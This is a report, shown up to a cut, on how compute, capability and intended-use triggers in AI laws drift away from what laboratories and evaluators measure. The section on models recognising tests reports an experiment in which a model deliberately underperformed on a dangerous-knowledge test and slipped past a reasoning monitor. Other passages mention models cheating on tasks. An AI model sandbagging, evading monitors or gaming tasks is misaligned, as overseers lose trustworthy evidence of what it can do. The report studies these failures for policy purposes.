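# How legal definitions of AI capability drift away from what engineers measure

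## What a legal trigger is and how it can drift from measurement

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) seldom apply to every AI product. The EU AI Act and the statutes of California, New York and Illinois put extra duties on a small number of powerful models and the companies that build them. A law's legal trigger is the test that decides which models, systems, companies or events come under its duties. Triggers can be based on an amount of computation, what a model can do, or the use for which a company sells its product. Laboratories and outside evaluators, by contrast, give a model tasks and record how well it performs, and their methods change within months. A trigger and a set of test results can therefore agree when a law passes and disagree a year later, and this growing gap is called drift.

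The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks for the most capable models, up to June 2026. According to its *Toward a Federal Framework*, they largely agree that developers must publish a safety framework and assess and reduce a model's risks, but they disagree on which models and companies must do so. This can affect which incidents are regulated. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has argued that a threshold of 10^26 training operations, taken alone, left the 2026 break-in by AI agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face outside regulation.

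### Why a law needs a trigger

Laws usually use triggers to keep duties proportionate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, argues that duties should match the risk an organisation creates and should not exceed what it has the resources to carry out. Its chapter on scoping defines a threshold as a rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to anything above that value. Such rules are common in other fields. US banking law treats banks with $250 billion or more in assets as systemically important, and the Fair Labor Standards Act exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from keeping certain records. "Trigger" is a broader term than "threshold" because it also covers tests that contain no number.

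Instead of setting a threshold, lawmakers could require every developer to take reasonable care and let a court decide later who had failed to. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) explains that the content of a rule is set before people act, while the content of a standard is set afterwards. A developer planning a training run that will cost tens of millions of dollars has good reason to want a rule. A numerical threshold is a rule, but a verbal description of dangerous ability is closer to a standard, because somebody still has to decide what the words mean for a particular model.

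*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) breaks the lawmaker's task into five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric corresponds to features of those models, at what value of the metric the risk begins, and what to require of models above that value. Drift mostly affects the answers about the metric and its threshold value. The metric can stop identifying the models lawmakers had in mind even if the risk and the duties stay the same.

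The first property of a good metric for a legal trigger is that someone other than the developer can check it. Bommasani and colleagues point to earlier AI policy in New York, which let firms decide for themselves whether they were in scope. The result was widespread "null compliance," in which firms published nothing and outsiders could not tell whether they were exempt or breaking the law.

If a law requires a developer to guard a model against theft during training, the developer has to know before training starts that the law applies. Bommasani and colleagues call the moment when a quantity first becomes measurable its "determination time."

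The metric should also be hard to game. Heim and Koessler observe that a developer who uses less computation in a training run, with the same methods, gets a weaker model, which discourages evasion. Test scores lack this protection. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, raises the possibility that developers could train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous ability while the ability itself remains. Companies can still evade a metric based on computation by counting it creatively or moving the work to a less regulated country.

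Lastly, the metric has to track the risk that the law is about. This is where the easily counted quantities do worst.

### Three families of trigger

A compute threshold sets a fixed amount of arithmetic used in training, so applying it doesn't require running the finished model. An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and training adjusts them by running data through the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP. The EU AI Act refers to "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" and sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the usual US figure.

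A capability description states in words what a model can do. The EU Act, for example, refers to capabilities that "match or exceed" those of "the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This describes the danger much more directly than a count of operations does. But it specifies no unit or test, so a regulator and a developer can read the same evaluation results and disagree about whether a model meets the description.

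Intended-use categories classify a product by what it is for, regardless of what is inside the model. The EU Act's key phrase is "intended purpose". Heim and Koessler explain that a law needs such categories alongside the others because bias and discrimination in hiring, education or public services come largely from where people apply a model, and training compute does not predict them. The same model could power a tool for ranking job applicants, which would carry heavy duties, and a tool for suggesting recipes, which would carry almost none. The legal category depends largely on what the provider states about the product and little on test performance.

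### The target and the proxy

Lawmakers want to prevent harm, such as a model helping someone to make a pathogen or break into a hospital's computers. Nobody can measure that harm directly before it happens, so the law uses a proxy, a quantity that is easier to check. One such proxy is training compute. According to Heim and Koessler, more compute tends to lower a model's loss, which is its error in predicting data, lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and the errors add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that each link had a correlation of 0.8 and that each quantity depended linearly only on the one before it. Compute and risk would then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that compute should not define the conditions under which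 a risky activity may go ahead, because capability is itself an imperfect proxy for risk and compute is a less direct one.

Any proxy with a line through it sorts models into four groups. The examples below assume a compute threshold.

| | Capable of serious harm | Not capable of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Above the line** | Rightly covered: a large new model that can find and exploit software flaws | Over-inclusion: a large, wastefully trained model that smaller ones now outperform |
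| **Below the line** | Under-inclusion: a smaller model with the same hacking ability, thanks to better training methods | Rightly left out: a translation tool |

Specialised models can also cause under-inclusion. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules that normally selects for low toxicity. When researchers reversed this to select for high toxicity, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in less than six hours, including known chemical agents and new compounds predicted to be at least as deadly.

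Lowering the threshold reduces the number of dangerous models missed but increases the number of harmless ones covered, and raising it does the opposite. Only a better proxy, or a second test applied after the first, reduces both errors together. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) notes that people differ in which error they would rather tolerate, and suggests that technically knowledgeable regulators could reduce the total number of errors by granting quick exemptions. Drift is the movement of models between the four groups after a law takes effect, while its text stays the same. It does not include the errors present on the day the law takes effect. For example, the lower-left cell may be nearly empty at enactment and fill up over the following years.

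Bommasani and colleagues treat the choice of metric as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what people can measure. A metric can describe the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of the model (including compute), the model's own properties (such as evaluation results) or its impact (such as the number of users). By default, they choose the kind that matches the policy's purpose and only then make concessions to practicality.

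| Quantity | When a developer can know it | What an outsider needs to check it | Relation to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | By estimate, before training | Records from the computing facility | Distant |
| Evaluation results | After development | Access to the model and an agreed test | Closer, if the test is trustworthy |
| Downstream impact | After deployment | Market monitoring, especially for models anyone can download | Close to the scale of possible harm |

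The third column is open to dispute. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that outsiders can reproduce evaluation results, whereas checking compute may require monitoring a developer's machines. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues nearly the opposite, noting that cloud providers already count chip-hours for billing, while evaluators who use different methods can reach different conclusions about the same model. Evaluations would be easier to verify than compute if outsiders had open access to the model and a standard test, but developers have been reluctant to grant that access and the field has not agreed on a test.

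The two works agree more closely on compute. Bommasani and colleagues conclude, as do Heim and Koessler, that if lawmakers use it at all, it may work best as a cheap first filter for deciding whom to examine more closely. Heim and Koessler add a sensible rule of thumb that more burdensome duties should depend on more precise metrics. Bommasani and colleagues also advise against generic measures of company size, because a small firm can build a very influential model and a large established one may only be experimenting. They want lawmakers to be able to replace the metric as well as change its threshold.

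### Four ways drift arises

Drift can begin when the relation between the proxy and capability changes. Compute thresholds date from a period when most of a model's ability came from pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Brundage and colleagues give pre-training compute as their example of a proxy going wrong, because two other factors have become relatively more important: reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers, and the computation a finished model uses to work out a reply. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly the same loss after pre-training, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

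Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training compute, partly because the later stages then used so little computation. They expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. One pair of models is not enough to establish how fast the link is weakening in general, but it does show a large rise in capability with almost no improvement in pre-training, the only stage Heim and Koessler proposed to count. Better algorithms also weaken the link, because they let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold.

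A second source of drift is change in the tests themselves. Engineers often measure capability with benchmarks, fixed sets of test tasks that they revise or replace as models improve. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence behind forecasts of AI progress, found that new versions of benchmarks did not always preserve the old scale and that testing procedures had changed over time. Suppose a law applied to any model scoring above 70 percent on a named test. If a model passed that threshold but scored 55 percent on a harder version that replaced the test, it would fall outside the law without having changed. Scores can also shift when questions are slightly reworded or leak into training data.

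Pretraining loss is a possible replacement for benchmarks because it has been steadier than most of them. But it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, which now produces much of the gain in capability. Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, values loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. As Lorica summarises Anthropic's argument, a cap on loss would give laboratories a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning.

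Timing is the third source of drift. The legal test and the measurement can both be accurate and still describe different moments. A developer can estimate compute before training, but has evaluation results only once the model exists and learns about its impact after release. Capabilities may then keep rising as users find better prompts and connect the model to new tools. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend attaching an expiry condition to each finding. Legal wording can also become outdated. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) observes that when policymakers wrote a large part of the documents it examined, they had in mind models several capability steps behind those now in use.

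The fourth source of drift is a difference in object, as when a statute regulates a model but the test results describe a system, or regulates a company but the danger lies in one particular use. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found the boundary between model and system unclear. Definitions of "AI system" and related terms appeared 83 times, and definitions of "AI model" and related terms only 43 times. The researchers propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus everything around it, including the user interface. On this definition, an evaluator who gives a model a web browser and a way to run code is measuring a system. The score may be weak evidence about the model alone, and another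 company could get a higher one by combining the same model with better tools.

Courts and regulators have already had to choose between the model and the system built around it. In China, a court convicted the developers of the chatbot AlienChat of producing obscene material because components of their system had elicited it from the underlying model. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its underlying model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but these did not change the model, which may still have contained the data.

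A company is an even broader object. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a developer's security, internal use of AI and decision-making as a whole, because a model can cause harm without becoming part of a public product. A trigger that depended on public release would miss such a model.

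## What laboratories and outside evaluators measure

When an AI company releases a powerful model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's safety tests and their results. Outside groups also publish measurements. The result of a capability evaluation can be a percentage of correct answers, a number of hours, a position on an index or a written judgement by experts. Each result covers only part of what a model can do and depends on how evaluators choose to run the test.

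### Question sets on dangerous knowledge

The cheapest test is a set of questions whose answers would be useful to someone trying to do harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes 322 questions about fixing failed virology experiments, from the biosecurity group SecureBio. Each question describes a laboratory situation and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Thirty-six virology experts averaged 22.1 percent. OpenAI set its indicative threshold at 31 percent, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78 percent.

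Results also depend on how the evaluator treats refusals. OpenAI trains its models to decline some biological questions, so an answer can be marked wrong because the model withheld information or because it lacked it. On 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33 percent, below the expert baseline of 80 percent. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score rose to 90 percent. Rescoring 16 of the 60 questions therefore moved Astra from below the baseline to above it.

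### Trials with novices

A model can answer questions about virology without being much use to a beginner at a laboratory bench. Uplift trials measure how much AI helps by randomly giving some participants access to it and comparing their results with those of the other participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which may be the largest such trial in a physical laboratory so far, followed 153 novices over eight weeks and 39 laboratory sessions. Some could use large language models, while the others could use only the internet. Their core tasks were growing mammalian cells, cloning DNA and producing a virus, which together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic material.

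In the group with AI, 5.2 percent completed the workflow, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group. If the groups were about equal in size, four people finished in the AI group and five in the internet group. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about three times in four (P = 0.759). With so few people finishing, the trial would probably have failed to detect even a doubling of the completion rate. The models date from the middle of 2025, so the result is weak evidence about those on sale in December 2026.

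In a trial of tasks done on a computer, by contrast, Scale Labs, working with SecureBio and university researchers, found that novices with AI outperformed trained experts on several biosecurity benchmarks and consistently outperformed a group limited to internet search. The results of the two trials are compatible, because knowing a procedure and carrying it out in a laboratory are different skills. But if a law referred to "meaningful help to a novice," whether a model met that definition would depend on which kind of trial a regulator accepted.

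### Cyber exercises

In a cyber exercise, the evaluator gives a model a computer and a target and records whether the model breaks in. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that information about the flaws had leaked into the training data, so it built a replacement from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On the new test, Astra took control of the target far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and wrote much less text. It also found two previously unknown flaws and used them as part of an attack.

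OpenAI then had experts direct Astra in attacking a hardened browser and operating system. The model built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a web page. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. This part of the assessment produced no score, although it is probably closer to a real attack than the benchmark is.

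### The time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon. This is the time a human expert needs for tasks that METR predicts the model will complete with a given reliability, usually 50 percent. It is not the length of time a model can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a program can check the answers.

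To estimate human times, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and manages its work step by step. The model makes six separate attempts at each task, up to a limit on time and on the amount of text it processes, and reviewers look for attempts that succeeded by cheating. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, which in this case falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, one way to write the curve is

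p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *p* is the chance of success and β sets how steeply it falls.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises METR's figures from May 2026 for the best public models. Their time horizon was about 12 hours at 50 percent reliability, with a range of 5 to 61 hours, and about 1.5 hours at 80 percent. These two horizons determine the curve relating success to task length. The chance of success is 80 percent when (t/h)^β equals one quarter, where t is the task length and h is the 50 percent horizon. Since 1.5 hours is one eighth of 12, β is about two-thirds. The curve then predicts that a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed on about 84 percent of tasks that take an expert one hour and 20 percent of those that take 96 hours.

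Several analysts have questioned how much a single time horizon means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a person. Difficulty for the models hardly changed from 2-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks, but rose almost steadily outside that range. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

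The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual spread between people would move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. That stability helps forecasters, who want to know the trend, more than regulators, who would have to decide whether a particular model had crossed a threshold.

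### Tests of AI research

Developers and evaluators pay special attention to whether models can do AI research, because that could speed up progress in every other ability. One approach applies the uplift trial to researchers. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that trains a model. METR randomly gave them either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

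Models do much worse when nobody can check the answer automatically. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors graded the results and rejected both.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's update in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still growing exponentially. One new task required models to design evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful.

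METR's assessment of a single model shows the same divide. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It also considered the model unlikely, with some uncertainty, to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

### Composite indexes

A composite index combines many benchmarks into one number. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on more than 40 benchmarks, according to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Epoch estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can place models on one scale even if they were not all tested on the same benchmarks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes another composite, the Intelligence Index.

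Such a scale has no natural zero or unit, so its makers have to choose both. If they add harder benchmarks and estimate everything again, an old model's score can change, just as it can when somebody revises a single benchmark. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the more basic objection that a small increase in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse, so equal gaps on a chart need not represent equal gains.

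A model's high position on an index is also weak evidence that it can do any one job well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Company capability thresholds

Leading developers use these results to decide whether a model has reached a company capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. Some laws now require developers to publish such thresholds. The table gives shortened versions of the main thresholds.

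| Company and threshold | Ability described | Finding in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5 as having it |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to new weapons | Claude Mythos 5.2 has not crossed it |
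| OpenAI, High biological and chemical capability | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats | OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as having it |
| OpenAI, Critical cyber capability | Attacks many well-protected systems without human intervention, or plans and executes new kinds of attack on them from a general goal | GPT-6 Astra has reached it |
| Google DeepMind, automation and acceleration of machine learning research | Two separate Critical Capability Levels | Gemini 4 Argon has reached neither, according to its model card as quoted by the forecasting company FutureSearch |

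OpenAI took several weeks to decide whether Astra met its Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. On 7 August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the threshold, and two days later it released the model with stronger safeguards. A model meets the threshold if it satisfies either of two conditions. The first requires working exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention." In explaining its decision, OpenAI described a model that could do this "without a person guiding each step", which is a looser test. The examples OpenAI published involved one hardened browser and one hardened operating system. The threshold does not specify how many systems count as "many", so experts had to judge whether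 such results were enough.

Anthropic's finding about biology relies even more on judgement. Its CB-2 threshold concerns weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a hypothetical well-resourced team that uses a model for work that would require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists if the best available AI models were those of 2023. No laboratory could safely run that comparison, so Anthropic has to infer the answer from expert reviews and narrower tests.

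The inference has become harder with successive models. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. In November 2026 it found that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) agreed with that finding but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

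Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met if either a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or the rate of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic explains that doubling the rate means fitting two years' progress into one. If progress normally multiplies effective computing by 9 each year, a year at double speed would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81. Doubling every researcher's output might produce a much smaller gain.

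METR suggested, in a heavily redacted study mentioned by Newsroom America, that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Whether this meets the threshold depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares the current pace with both the pace it would otherwise expect and the fastest pace it has seen sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

The thresholds also change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. In the May version, it revised the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern." The company also writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In a footnote to version 3.4, Anthropic explains that "catastrophic risk" has its plain meaning there, and that separate compliance documents deal with the definition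 in California's statute, SB 53.

### Tests that wear out

A benchmark stops distinguishing between models once the best ones get nearly everything right, a condition called saturation. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is one example. OpenAI also suspects that two of its four tests for the High biological level are saturated, and may retire them. For the Critical level, it is retiring two of its three biological design tests and has added three that it considers more informative. A "below Critical" finding in September 2026 therefore rests on a different set of tests from one made a year earlier.

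The time horizon has the same problem. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed humans on only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. In its progress report for February, METR described the new set as "now nearly saturated." *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

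Cheating adds to the uncertainty. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. Evaluators' own mistakes add to it too. METR estimated the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours in February 2026, corrected a statistical error in March, and now lists about 12 hours. A law with a 13-hour threshold would have covered Opus 4.6 in February and stopped covering it in March.

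A statute could specify a fixed version of a test to prevent such movements, but that version would saturate within a year or so. If it instead referred to the latest version, the test would stay useful, but a private organisation could change who had legal duties by revising the test.

### One model, several scores

Elicitation means the prompts, tools, training and running time that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance. Its effects can be large even though the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same. OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, makes a convenient worked example. METR looked at tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded in every attempt on about a third of them, failed in every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose that its chance of success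 on each of the mixed tasks was one half. Its average score for a single attempt would then be

1/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 50 percent.

Now suppose that it may try each task six times and submit any attempt that works, which is possible whenever a program can check the answer. All six attempts at a mixed task would fail only once in 64 cases, so the score becomes

1/3 + (1/3 × 63/64) ≈ 66 percent.

The second procedure uses about six times as much inference compute, the operations a finished model performs when it does a task. If a law set its threshold at 60 percent, GPT-5 would fall below it under the first procedure and above it under the second. More attempts would not help with the one-third of tasks that GPT-5 always failed, although a better tool might.

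Evaluators can also restrict how much a model reasons before answering. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra competition mathematics problems without letting it write out any reasoning. Astra's 50 percent time horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a similar estimate, probably 15 to 40 minutes, on a wider set of tasks. METR also reports time horizons, and its figure for the best public models in May was 12 hours. But METR lets models reason, use tools and work through many steps, mostly on software tasks, so its figure isn't directly comparable with the others.

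Safeguards also affect scores. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong protections against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. An evaluator who tests Fable on dangerous tasks is partly measuring those protections. This may suit a law about products on sale, but not one about what a thief could do with stolen weights.

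### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators usually assume that a model is trying to do well. This assumption has become less reliable because newer models sometimes reason about how they will be graded or monitored. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. A model that recognises a test could behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

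OpenAI tested whether it would notice a model deliberately underperforming, or sandbagging. It told Astra to do badly on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and the model's accuracy fell from 84.8 percent to 68.9 percent. OpenAI then told Astra to avoid detection too. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of Astra's deliberate wrong answers. When GPT-5.6 Sol received the same instructions, the same monitor caught nearly all of that model's deliberate wrong answers. Part of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which was given the whole record except those instructions, caught almost none for either model.

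Astra was following instructions in this experiment, so the result shows what it can do, not what it tends to do. OpenAI still concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging. It also describes its evaluations as a lower bound, since better prompts, further training or longer runs might reveal more. A high score obtained without cheating is therefore good evidence that a model has an ability, while a low score is much weaker evidence that it lacks one. Anthropic's finding on Mythos 5.2 and biology rests on this weaker kind of evidence, as does any decision to leave a model outside a law's scope because it did badly on a test.

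## How laws define and count training compute

When a law uses a compute threshold, a developer can estimate before training starts whether the law will apply by multiplying a few planned quantities. The laws and proposals below use only three threshold values, but they attach different consequences to them and do not all count the same operations.

| Law or proposal | Figure (operations) | Role of the figure | Status |
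|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 | Presumption that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| European Commission guidelines | More than 10^23 | Indicator that a model is general-purpose, if it generates language, or images or video from text | Published 18 July 2025; not binding |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reporting to the federal government | Issued October 2023; revoked January 2025 |
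| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Definition of a frontier model | Enacted 29 September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act, as first signed | More than 10^26 and over $100 million in compute; or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Definition of a frontier model | Signed 19 December 2025; replaced March 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | Definition of a frontier model | Signed 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
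| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Definition of a frontier model | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, enforcement decree | At least 10^26 | Safety duties for the largest systems | In force since January 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | More than 10^26 | Definition of a frontier model | Discussion draft, 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | More than 10^26, adjustable by rule | Definition of a frontier model | Introduced in the House 23 July 2026 |

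Under Article 51, a provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. In the three state laws, 10^26 is part of the definition, so a developer whose model exceeds it cannot avoid coverage by proving that the model is weak, and a regulator cannot apply the law to a dangerous model below it.

### Where the figures came from

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) introduced the US threshold of 10^26 operations. No model on the market had passed it at the time, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order.

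State legislators kept the threshold anyway. California used it in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, and again in SB 53. The Illinois threshold matches the one in the executive order, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, and Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026) reports the same number in the federal bill. The Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis for it. Setting the threshold above every existing model is a sensible way to cover only the next generation, but no one had measured danger at that level.

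The order set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. None of the three state laws has a separate threshold for such models, so only their general threshold of 10^26 operations applies. A biological model trained with 10^24 operations would have exceeded the order's threshold but would fall far short of the state laws' threshold.

EU legislators set the AI Act's training compute threshold, 10^25 operations, within the range of existing models. When they agreed on the Act in December 2023, the Commission expected the threshold to cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The Act says it uses cumulative training compute because this helps to identify high-impact capabilities, but that reason doesn't explain why the threshold is 10^25.

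The EU derived its 10^23 figure more explicitly. Recital 98 of the Act treats models as general-purpose if they have at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and were trained on a large amount of data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) convert this description into compute based on eight widely used models with roughly a billion parameters. Their training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23.

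The Commission's choice of example models affected the threshold. Its draft had proposed 10^22 floating-point operations, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission then dropped several examples below 10^23 because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research, and it raised the threshold tenfold. Among the remaining eight examples, larger models did not always use more training compute. One model with 600 million parameters is above the threshold because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens and falls below the threshold.

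The Commission treats 10^23 training operations only as an indicator that a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a model trained with fewer than 10^23 can still qualify if it is competent at a wide range of tasks.

### What New York removed

New York began with a more complicated definition than California's. According to JD Supra, a model could qualify under the RAISE Act as first signed in two ways. Its training could use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. Or a developer could create it by distillation, which means training a smaller or cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, if the stronger one was a frontier model and the new one's compute cost more than $5 million.

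Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with the legislature to change it. The amendments removed the cost floor and the distillation clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The definitions in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) now match California's nearly word for word.

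Without the cost floor, the law covers any training run of more than 10^26 operations, however cheap such runs become. But because the distillation clause was also deleted, the law does not cover a model that gains much of a frontier model's ability through a small training run. That clause was the only part of these state definitions that could cover a model because of the ability of the model it was distilled from, whatever the size of its own training run.

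### Estimating the number of operations

Developers can estimate training compute from the design of the model or from the machines that train it. The European Commission accepts either method. For many large language models, the design-based estimate is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where *C* is training compute, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of one training step. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, so the total is 2 + 4 = 6 per parameter per token.

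Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25.

That is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of California's. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, almost as many, but the model uses only 37 billion parameters for any one token:

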